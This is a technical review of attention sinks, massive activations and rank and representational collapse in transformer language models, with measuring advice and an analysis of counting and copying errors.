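Entropy and the first direction's share are the same for both prompts, even though the tokens have nothing in common in one and are nearly parallel in the other. Effective rank is also low for both, though less extreme, because it does not square the singular values. Only the distance from the mean and the cosine similarity distinguish the two prompts.

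For the same reason, $e^{H}$ can never exceed the effective rank. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states this inequality backwards. The first column is a counterexample to that version, since the effective rank is 19.7 and $e^{H}$ is 1.1.

Trained models do contain such tokens. A massive activation is an extremely large value in one or a few coordinates of a token's representation, and *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts the size at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value in the layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced where these values begin and end in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward networks are counted separately. They appear at block 4 and pass along the skip connections almost unchanged until block 62 cancels them by adding values of the same size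 and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer.

Massive activations occur mostly at first tokens, along with delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Sun and colleagues tried every item in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models as the first token of a prompt, and at least 98% of them produced massive activations there. The same items rarely did so in later positions.

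Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token forces the whole matrix to look nearly rank one. Let $c$ be the first token's energy divided by the energy of all the other tokens. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their energy. Then

$$q_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

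The bound follows from the definition of the first singular direction, which holds at least as much energy as any other direction. The direction of the first token holds all of that token's energy, plus whatever energy the other tokens have along it. In the 100-token example, $c$ is 101 and $\alpha$ is 0, so the bound is 99.0%, which is exactly the true share. A high $q_1$ also limits the entropy, because it leaves little energy for other directions.

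Under the theorem, $q_1$ can be high because the first token's vector is very long or because the other tokens align closely with it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that alignment contributes little in the layers with massive activations. On 100 text samples, their bounds were loose in the early layers of Pythia 410M but almost exact in its middle layers. The low entropy there comes from the length of one token's vector and would occur whether or not the other tokens had become alike.

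### Compression valleys

Studies often find low entropy in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of WikiText prompts in Pythia 410M and found that it dropped sharply in the middle of the network and then recovered, a pattern known as a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. It was much less pronounced in BERT, an encoder. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same high-low-high pattern in Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reports that entropy dropped sharply after the first layer and then rose to a peak around layer 27.

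Massive activations fit one of Skean and colleagues' results better than their own explanation of the valley, which was that the model was filtering out unneeded information. The outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network were only mildly compressed, and the large drop appeared once the skip connection had added the old representation back. The skip connection carries the long first token from layer to layer.

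To test the link, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school maths problems through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the length of the first token's vector and the sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. Entropy fell when the vector's length jumped, and the correlation between their layer-to-layer changes was −0.9 ± 0.18 across models. The correlation between the change in length and the change in sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58 ± 0.25. LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so its length changes little between layers. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, but they tested these on a single prompt.

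The theorem implies that a strong negative correlation is almost inevitable once the first token's norm is large enough. The observed correlation of −0.9 is good evidence that first tokens in real models have norms that large, but it is not evidence about the other tokens.

They also deleted what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, changing nothing else in that layer. The first token is normally about a hundred times as long as the others, but after the deletion it stayed within about twice their length. Entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped to zero from a range of 0.85 to 1.0.

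The change in sink rate is more informative, since removing a very long row from the matrix automatically raises its entropy. The size of the entropy effect is also unclear, because the paper gives the values in bits but labels the same quantity "normalized" in its figures. If 0.5 means half the maximum entropy, the matrix for a 100-token prompt has the equivalent of ten equally strong directions. If it means 0.5 bits, the matrix is still close to rank one, since even two equally strong directions give 1 bit.

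In other models, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and only deleting all of them removes the compression completely. In some models, attention sinks remain even when the compression goes away. Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently, because its first token has a large norm from the start and the norms of the other tokens shrink.

From these results Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a hypothesis about how models use their depth:

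- **Mix** (roughly the first 20% of layers): heads attend broadly and tokens gather context.
- **Compress** (20% to 85%): massive activations appear, entropy falls, and sinks limit further mixing.
- **Refine** (the last 15%): the other tokens grow until their lengths are closer to that of the first, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the token itself or the one before it.

Simple classifiers trained on each layer's representations did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, so whatever happens in the middle layers does not destroy the information that classifiers need. Next-token prediction kept improving until the last layer, and in several models it improved fastest in the last phase.

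The weak part of the hypothesis is the claim that the model compresses its content. Its main support is the low entropy of the whole matrix, but the 100-token example shows that this entropy can be close to zero while every ordinary token keeps its own direction. To support the claim, we would need to see entropy fall in the middle layers even when the first token is left out of the matrix.

The valley is also unlikely to explain individual mistakes. In Pythia 410M, the main transition comes at layer 5 whatever the input, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the massive activation values as largely unchanging across inputs. A property that is the same for right and wrong answers fails the second of our four tests. How strongly heads attend to the sink does vary between prompts, so it remains a possible explanation.

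A model also doesn't need massive activations to predict text well. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the normalisation. Adding a normalisation after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Attention sinks remained about as common. The theorem no longer guarantees a deep valley in a model like this.

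### Centring and normalising

Centring the data, by subtracting the mean token, or normalising each token's length can change the results completely.

Normalising the tokens solves the problem of the long token, but centring does not. In the 100-token example, normalising gives all the tokens equal weight, and the entropy reaches its maximum of 4.61. Centring subtracts the mean, which is only a hundredth of the way towards the first token, so the first direction still holds 99.0% of the energy.

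For the 64 tokens with a large shared part, centring removes the similarity we wanted to detect. Only differences between the private vectors remain, and the entropy rises from 0.10 to 4.14 nats. The higher entropy shows that the differences between tokens cover many directions, but not how small those differences are. We should therefore keep the shared part when measuring whether tokens are alike, and remove it when measuring how varied their differences are. Token vectors need normalising before we compute their distance from the mean, while cosine similarity already includes this step. For effective rank, entropy and the first direction's share, we should either normalise the vectors or remove tokens with very large norms.

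Normalising also brings the measurement closer to what the layers receive as input. In most current models, attention and the feed-forward network receive a normalised copy of each token, so the first token's enormous length never reaches them. Sun and colleagues show that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, whatever the original words were. The skip connection still carries the full length forward, so the raw measurement is also worth keeping.

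Wang measured these effects in Qwen3-0.6B, using about 31,000 tokens pooled from 256 texts. At layer 14 of 28, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank calculated from the eigenvalues of the centred data, which equals $e^{H}$, was 1.06 out of 1,024. Calculated from singular values, as in the formula above, it was 120 without centring and 121 with it. Normalising each token raised the eigenvalue-based figure from 1.06 to 309. These four values all describe the same layer of an undamaged model, and several papers would call any of them "the effective rank". At the last layer, where the massive activations are gone, normalising only changed the effective rank from 192.9 to 192.2.

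Wang also damaged the model on purpose. After 1,000 steps of training on the same eight examples, its loss on other text was 75% higher than that of a model trained normally, and its eigenvalue-based effective rank was nearly twice as high, at 329 against 175. When Wang set the learning rate much too high, the singular-value version of effective rank fell in all three runs with centring but rose in two of the three without it. Damage therefore does not always lower effective rank. Because centring can reverse the direction of the change, that direction is uncertain when a paper omits whether it centred the data.

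### What to compare the numbers with

An effective rank of 500 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured 21 models on inputs of 2,000 tokens and divided effective rank by its largest possible value. At the last layer, the six transformers kept an average of 87.3% of their peak value. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 0.576 and ended at 0.527. With random Gaussian weights it ended at 0.012, so training prevented a collapse that the architecture alone would have produced in this model. Qwen2.5-32B ended lower after training (0.372) than with random weights (0.554).

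*ShiftRAG* (2026), by contrast, reports that tokens become more aligned and effective rank falls in the late layers of Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, and calls this rank collapse. It examines the use of these models to represent documents for search, where a moderate loss of variety may matter. But a fall in the last layers is compatible with a final value at nine-tenths of the peak, which is far from complete collapse. Hoang and colleagues' final value may also slightly understate collapse, because it includes the model's last normalisation and the values for earlier layers do not.

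### A measuring procedure

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. **Measure every layer separately.** An average over layers would mix the valley with the layers around it. Report cosine similarity, effective rank and entropy together, with the formula for each and a note on whether the data were centred or normalised.

2. **Measure with and without sink tokens.** Remove the first token, any token much longer than the median in its layer, and any token that draws a large share of attention. A relative threshold for length also works for models like Gemma 7B, where most tokens shrink. Remove these tokens from the matrix after the model has run, not from the model itself. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* notes that deleting massive activations inside a model can make it fail, whereas replacing them with their average values need not. If the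 collapse disappears along with a handful of tokens, the rest had not collapsed.

3. **Use several prompt lengths, but the same number of rows.** Longer prompts have a higher possible rank, and they also dilute the first token. If the 100-token example grew to 10,000 tokens of length 10, the first token's share of the energy would fall from 99% to about 50%, with no change in how alike the others were. Measuring only the last 200 tokens of each prompt, as the text before them grows, separates the effect of context from the effect of counting more vectors.

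4. **Run shuffled and random text as well.** Shuffle the words before the model reads them, since reordering the rows afterwards changes nothing. In Pythia 410M, Skean and colleagues found that random tokens raised entropy mainly in the first few layers, and that repeated tokens lowered it sharply in the middle ones. A repetitive document can therefore have low entropy without anything having gone wrong. If real text and shuffled text give the same value, the measure is picking up the vocabulary or the architecture rather than the meaning.

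5. **Record the number format.** *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* calls massive activations the main obstacle to running models at low precision. The common bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it stores a value near 1,000 to the nearest 4, and smaller differences between tokens in that coordinate vanish. The float16 format is finer, but cannot hold a number above 65,504, which the square of 1,000 exceeds many times over. Wang ran the model in bfloat16 and added up the statistics in 64-bit precision, which protects the calculation but cannot restore what the model has already rounded away. Repeating a few prompts with the model itself in 32-bit precision shows how much of the similarity comes from rounding.

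## What attention sinks do

The first token, whose very long vector can make a healthy matrix look collapsed, is usually also an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a more efficient way to run models on endless text. A decoder stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020.

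The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. They argue that the first tokens receive this weight because every later token can attend to them.

This also explains why deleting sinks does so much damage. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. Without the sink, softmax divides by a much smaller total, and the other weights become ten times as large. The head, which was contributing almost nothing, now adds a full-sized average of the remaining tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that Hugging Face, NVIDIA and OpenAI have since adopted the remedy of treating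 sinks separately.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, devised the sink rate that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a prompt of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\Big]$$

The brackets count a head as 1 if its average attention to the first token exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, and as 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and prompts of 64 tokens, and they acknowledge that the choice of threshold has no principled basis. The sink rate is 99% for LLaMA3-8B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT2-XL. The kind of text barely affects the rate, which is still 91% for LLaMA3-8B on random tokens. Sinks are therefore normal in working models, and the presence of one is not a sign of failure.

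### How a head can do almost nothing

A head's output for a token is the weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. Suppose a head gives the first token, whose value vector has length 0.2, a weight of 0.95. The remaining 0.05 goes to tokens whose value vectors have length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.19 and the others together contribute at most 0.5, so the output has a length of at most 0.69.

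The layer multiplies this average by the output matrix and adds the result to the token's old representation. If the output matrix preserves length and the old representation has length 50, the head changes the representation by less than 1.4%. If the head had attended only to ordinary tokens, it could have changed the representation by up to 20%. Researchers call the first case a near-no-op, after the computing term for an instruction that does nothing. The term describes one head's effect on one token, and other heads and the feed-forward network may still change that token a great deal.

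The longest vector in the layer can have such a short value because normalisation removes its length before attention begins, and the value matrix can then shrink vectors that point in its direction. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values were both much shorter than those of other tokens. The attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key on its own lowers the score. The cosine makes up for this because the other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key.

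An experiment with small LLaMA-style models gives good evidence that heads use the sink because attending to it adds little to their output. Gu and colleagues added to every head a learned key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. After training, 73% of heads had a sink on this artificial key and none had one on the first token, while validation loss barely changed. The researchers then replaced the zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length. At length 5, the share of heads with a sink on the artificial key fell to 44%. At length 20, it was under 2%, and 26% of heads had a sink on the first token instead.

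### The case for protection

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, their term for the blending of information between tokens that leads to rank collapse, representational collapse and over-squashing. They started from the sensitivity bound in *Transformers need glasses!* and extended it to layers with several heads:

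$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha_{ji} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ji} + \frac{\delta_{ij}}{H}$$

As before, the left side is the sensitivity of token $j$ after $L$ layers to input token $i$, and the right side adds up the attention-weighted routes between them. The term $\delta_{ij}$ accounts for the skip connection and is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change.

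An example with four tokens, two layers and one head shows how a sink limits how much a change to the second token can affect the fourth. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the sum over routes is 0.77. If every token after the first instead gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly, the sum is 0.07. The sink therefore reduces the bound on the effect to less than a tenth of its value under even attention.

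The causal mask makes the first token especially suited to being a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so no later token can change it, and information from the second token cannot reach the fourth through it. A sink in the middle of a text would be less safe to attend to, because it could already have gathered information from the tokens before it.

The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token usually changes them too. It is also only an upper limit, so a direct measurement is more informative. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and measured how much the representations of all tokens changed at each layer of Gemma 7B. Without the special token that normally begins every prompt, the substitution changed the representations far more, and the attention patterns of the heads they examined became much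 smoother.

This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from one pair of prompts. Removing the token also puts Gemma in a state that did not occur in training, so the extra sensitivity may partly reflect general damage. Gradually reducing attention to the sink while keeping the token in place would better separate the two effects.

In a second Gemma experiment, Barbero and colleagues asked the model to sum a growing list of numbers. The final-layer token vectors stayed further from their mean when the prompt included the beginning token, and the gap widened as the list grew. They did not divide the distance by the norm of the matrix, so differences in vector length could account for some of the gap.

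If sinks limit mixing, models that face more mixing should develop more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts developed progressively more until the effect levelled off. The validation losses were similar, so the short-context models hadn't simply failed to learn.

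They also compared three released models from one family, with a stricter threshold of 0.8 in place of 0.3.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink rate at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The last column gives the share of heads, not of attention. For the largest model, it implies that the first token receives at least 62% of all attention (0.78 × 0.8). The trend supports the protection account, but it can't show that depth is responsible because the models also differ in width and heads per layer. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five families and found that larger models had more sinks only in the Pythia family. Their lower threshold may have hidden some of the trend, because a model that already scores 99% can hardly score higher.

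### Why losing the first token is so costly

Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 30 billion tokens. They put the same special token at the start of every training text for some models but not for others.

| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed first token | With the special token | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| No fixed first token | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
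| Fixed first token | With the special token | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Fixed first token | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The model in the last two rows depends on its special token, but the model in the first two rows reaches the same loss without one, by using whatever token comes first. Another model, whose tokens could attend only within their own document, had a sink rate of 28% and a slightly lower loss of 2.67.

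The experiment therefore shows that one trained model relies on a token, but not that every model design needs one. To establish that need, one would have to train models that cannot form sinks and find that they perform worse. Gu and colleagues found little difference in loss when they trained a one-billion-parameter model with an attention function whose weights need not sum to 1. The model had a sink rate of about 2% and a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for the softmax version.

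Xiao and colleagues had already found the same kind of learned dependence. They trained two 160-million-parameter models, one in the ordinary way and one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, the ordinary model's perplexity was 28 and the second model's was 1,235. Restoring the sink token lowered the second model's perplexity to 18. A model trained with a sink that is always present relies on it more, so its predictions worsen more when the sink is removed.

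### The case for heads that switch off

In the rival account, sinks exist because many heads need to change a token's representation only occasionally. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning token. The value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the beginning token, so the head works like an if-else statement whose default is to change nothing.

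Súkeník and colleagues asked whether a head could switch off without an attention sink. In their setup, a head must copy an earlier token's vector for some tokens and output exactly zero for the rest. One alternative would be to average earlier tokens so that they cancel out. Another would be for each token to attend to itself and have a value of zero.

They proved that, under two conditions, a head can output zero only by attending to the first token, whose value they assume is zero. The first condition is that the tokens in every prompt either are linearly independent or all lie on one side of some plane through the origin, so no weighted average of them can be zero. The second is that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs, so the value matrix cannot erase a token that a later position may need to copy. Conversely, attending fully to a token whose value is zero gives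 zero output, so under these conditions a head is switched off exactly when it forms a sink.

Their measurements on pretrained models support the geometric conditions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the beginning token never had a positive cosine similarity with any other token. This arrangement also lets any group of tokens attend to the sink. The theorem concerns perfect solutions, though, and a real head only has to come close to zero.

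*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a related result for a specific task. Each sequence contains one trigger, where the model must output the mean of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning token. At every other position, it must output zero. The first theorem states that if a single attention layer has a small enough worst-case error, then with high probability the layer gives the beginning token nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger.

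The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero. The value matrix must then shrink that token to almost nothing, and the same must hold for many other possible tokens. Swapping one of these tokens for another just before a trigger changes the correct average but barely changes the layer's output, so the output must be wrong for at least one of them.

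The theorem has strong assumptions. The network contains only attention, without skip connections, normalisation or feed-forward networks. Every token carries a flag that marks it as the beginning, the trigger or neither, and its other coordinates are independent draws from a continuous distribution. For networks with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. The experiments used sequences of 16 tokens and included skip connections in the deeper models. A network with four layers of four heads solved the task with one head that had no sink.

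Súkeník and colleagues also object to the assumption that any pair of tokens that can occur late in a sequence can also occur at positions two and three. The proof step that moves tokens into a short sequence requires this, but ordinary language may not satisfy it. They show that Ran-Milo's main theorem follows from their more general version, which does not need the assumption.

Ran-Milo also constructed a network that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. A head can then output zero by giving every token zero weight. A sink is therefore necessary when softmax is combined with a task that sometimes requires no output, but this result doesn't extend to transformers in general.

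### Why not attend to yourself?

A head can avoid mixing tokens without a sink if each token attends only to itself. No information would then pass between tokens, and attention would act like another feed-forward network. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention because the weights lie on the diagonal of the attention matrix. They found heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal in all three models they checked: 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

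They argue that sinks are more common than the diagonal pattern, in which every token attends to itself, because sinks need smaller weights and training usually penalises large ones. In their simplest case, a prompt has $T+1$ mutually perpendicular tokens, and $\kappa$ is the strength needed to make attention sharp. The penalty on the combined query-key matrix is $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$ if every token attends to the first one, and $\kappa(T+1)$ if every token attends to itself. For 1,024 tokens, these penalties are $32\kappa$ and $1{,}024\kappa$. One direction is enough to identify the sink, but the diagonal pattern requires distinguishing every token from all the others.

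The comparison is less one-sided when it includes the rest of the block. A token that attends to itself (the diagonal pattern) receives an update that may reduce the work left for the feed-forward network, while a sink provides no such help. Súkeník and colleagues therefore trained single blocks with each pattern on a copying task. Beyond 100 tokens, the cost of the sink solution grew roughly as prompt length to the power 0.09, and that of the diagonal solution as prompt length to the power 0.94.

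A result from Gu and colleagues partly fits this explanation. Raising the penalty on large weights from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate of their small models from 18% to 41%. But the rate was still 15% with no penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause of sinks.

### How the first token becomes the sink

The need for protection and the need to switch off don't explain how training singles out one token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to an asymmetry in the causal mask. The first token keeps its own value vector, while later tokens receive averages. If a head averages 100 independent vectors evenly, the result varies only a tenth as much as a single vector. The first token therefore stands out before the model has learned to treat it specially.

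In Llama-2-7B, they traced this difference through the first layer. The output matrix preserves it, and a few feed-forward neurons with very large weights respond strongly only to the first token. Their output goes mostly into a few coordinates, which produces a massive activation. After the next normalisation, the first token points almost entirely along one coordinate, whose value is about 260 times the average size of a coordinate. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same for every prompt, and many heads have queries that match it.

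Li and colleagues tested the start of this chain by creating sinks elsewhere. When they stopped a token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask unchanged and amplified the difference between that token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, which lengthens the vector without changing its direction, did not create a sink. These interventions make a convincing case that a lack of averaging can produce a sink. They do not show what purpose the sink serves, and Li and colleagues present their account as complementary to the no-op explanation.

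Their proposed remedy is harder to interpret. They normalised each head's output in models of 152 million parameters, which suppressed the sinks and slightly lowered the validation loss, from 2.78 to 2.74. They attribute this to evening out the variance between positions. But normalisation also scales a near-zero output back up to ordinary size, so the sinks might have vanished because attending to them no longer switched the head off.

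*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces attention sinks to an early layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B, and finds clear sinks from the next layer on. It concludes that sinks result from "representation collapse" and not from softmax. Here the term means that the first token ends up with nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. This is different from both oversmoothing and representational collapse, so the finding gives no reason to regard a sink as a symptom of either.

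The claim that softmax does not cause attention sinks is also too strong. When Gu and colleagues added an artificial key, attention concentrated on that key even though the models had no massive activations. Sun and colleagues greatly reduced massive activations without making sinks less common. Deleting the massive activations does remove the sink in some models, but sinks can evidently form in softmax heads without them.

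The same paper tested how much attention to the first token is useful. Before each later attention layer in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the researchers set some of that token's coordinates to zero, starting with those that normalisation amplifies most. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, and zeroing all of them cut it to 37.9. A model fine-tuned with all the coordinates zeroed from the start scored 62.2, so most of the drop came from removing coordinates the model had been trained to use.

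### Where the accounts part

Much of the evidence fits equally well whether sinks protect against excessive mixing or switch heads off, because a head that outputs nothing also mixes nothing. Even the context-length experiment does not distinguish the two explanations, because longer texts bring more mixing but also contain more irrelevant tokens that an idle head has to avoid attending to.

Ran-Milo's single-layer networks are more informative because they develop strong sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, even though they have no further layers over which smoothing could build up. Sinks can therefore form without being needed to protect against smoothing with depth. Deeper models could still benefit from this protection, and the direct evidence for the benefit is reasonable. Súkeník and colleagues found that more even attention makes tokens more alike in most trained heads, and a head with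 a strong sink spreads little attention over ordinary tokens.

The proofs do not support Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. They show that softmax heads need sinks to output zero, but preventing over-mixing requires only that tokens stop exchanging information, which diagonal attention also achieves. It is mainly the protection account that predicts sinks should increase with depth even when the width, the number of heads per layer and the training data stay the same. The LLaMA 3.1 comparison is compatible with this prediction but varies several of these factors at once.

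*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists worse hallucination among the effects of sinks. The worry is that attention given to an uninformative token is lost to informative ones. This does no harm when a head has nothing to retrieve, but if the head should have copied the 45-day notice period from page 20 of the contract, attending to the sink instead could lead the model to answer 30 days, which is wrong.

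The overall sink rate cannot distinguish these cases, because nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B counts as a sink head on nearly every kind of text. Finding the harmful case requires identifying the heads that retrieve the notice period when the model answers correctly, then checking whether those heads attend to the sink when the model answers wrongly.

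## Copying and counting errors in repetitive text

Language models also fail at tasks that require almost no understanding of the text, and the theory makes its most specific predictions about some of these. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model in early 2024, for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when asked for the first digit of a row that began with a zero. It also did better when ones and zeros alternated, or when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a one.

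Gemini also made errors on four counting tasks: adding up a row of ones, counting the ones in a row of ones, counting the ones in a random row that was about 70% ones, and counting how often "car" appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt showed it how to split the row into groups of five. The most common answer by far was 100. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemini was making a crude estimate instead of counting, much as people judge a small number of objects at a glance.

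### How two prompts end up with one representation

Their theorem on representational collapse, which compares a prompt of $n$ tokens with a copy that repeats the last one, assumes that all token representations stay within fixed bounds and that the effect of position on attention scores fades to zero with distance. For any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, the final representations of the two last tokens then satisfy

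$$\lVert v_n^{(L)} - v_{n+1}^{*(L)}\rVert_1 < \epsilon$$

once $n$ is large enough. The star marks the longer prompt.

The proof works one layer at a time. The skip connection adds the same vector in both prompts because their last tokens are identical, which is why the theorem requires a repeated token. With bounded scores, the attention weight of any single token shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows (dispersion), so the extra token matters less and less. The remaining weights also converge across the two prompts if moving every earlier token one place further from the end barely changes its score. The two attention averages therefore become nearly equal, and so do the inputs to the next layer.

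The assumption about position is necessary for this argument. If a token's score were 1 at even distances from the end and 0 at odd ones, repeating the last token would flip every earlier token's score. The two sets of attention weights would then not converge as the text got longer.

Limited number precision can make two long, repetitive prompts indistinguishable. Suppose a prompt is a row of ones and zeros, each digit's value is the digit itself, and attention weights them all equally. A row of 99 ones and a zero averages 0.990, and adding a second zero lowers the average to 0.980. With 499 ones, the two averages are 0.998 and 0.996. The bfloat16 format can store only multiples of 1/256 in this range, so it rounds both to 255/256, and the model can no longer use this average to tell the two prompts apart. Storing numbers with fewer digits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, should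 make prompts indistinguishable at shorter lengths.

Barbero and colleagues checked this in a trained model, Gemma 7B. They asked it how many ones a row contained, then added another one and measured how far the last-layer representation moved. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying prompt, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart, and they recommend such separators as a simple remedy. They also suggest restricting attention to a window of recent tokens, as Gemma 2 does in part.

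In their later paper on attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse, and they describe rank collapse as the much stronger condition. So even if representational collapse did cause a counting error, the error would not be evidence of oversmoothing.

### Why the first digit might be easier

Representational collapse does not explain why the first digit was easier to report than the last. For this, Barbero and colleagues use their over-squashing bound, which limits how strongly the final representation $y_n$ can respond to input token $i$:

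$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C\sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=n}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{A^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}}{\beta_\ell}+\delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}\right)$$

Each sequence $k_0, \dots, k_L$ is a route from the input token to the last position. At every layer, a signal can stay in place or move to a later position, but the causal mask prevents it from moving back. The constant $\beta_\ell$ accounts for normalisation, $\delta$ again for the skip connection, and $C$ for the feed-forward networks and the final normalisation.

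A signal from an early token can pass through more positions, so it has more routes. The table shows this for five tokens and three layers, with even attention and the constants set to 1.

| Input token | Routes to the last position | Sum over routes, attention only | Sum over routes, with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.67 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.08 | 1.15 |
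| 4 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.73 |

With attention alone, the last token has almost no influence on the output. Skip connections largely restore that influence, because the token's only route to the output is to stay in its own position at every layer. But in the main copying test on Gemini, the question came after the digits, so the final zero was in the position of token 4, which has the lowest bound on influence.

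The bound treats attention weights as fixed, but a zero among hundreds of ones could influence the answer by attracting attention. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) also criticises this assumption. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it cannot establish that the model is actually more sensitive to early tokens.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They gave several models a row of 190 zeros to continue, then changed some of the zeros to ones. Changes near the end affected the next digit most, and changes near the beginning had almost no effect. Continuing a row is a different task from reporting its first digit, and recent digits are naturally more relevant to it. Still, models evidently can be much more sensitive to late tokens than to early ones, regardless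 of how many routes each token has to the output.

### Gaps in the explanation

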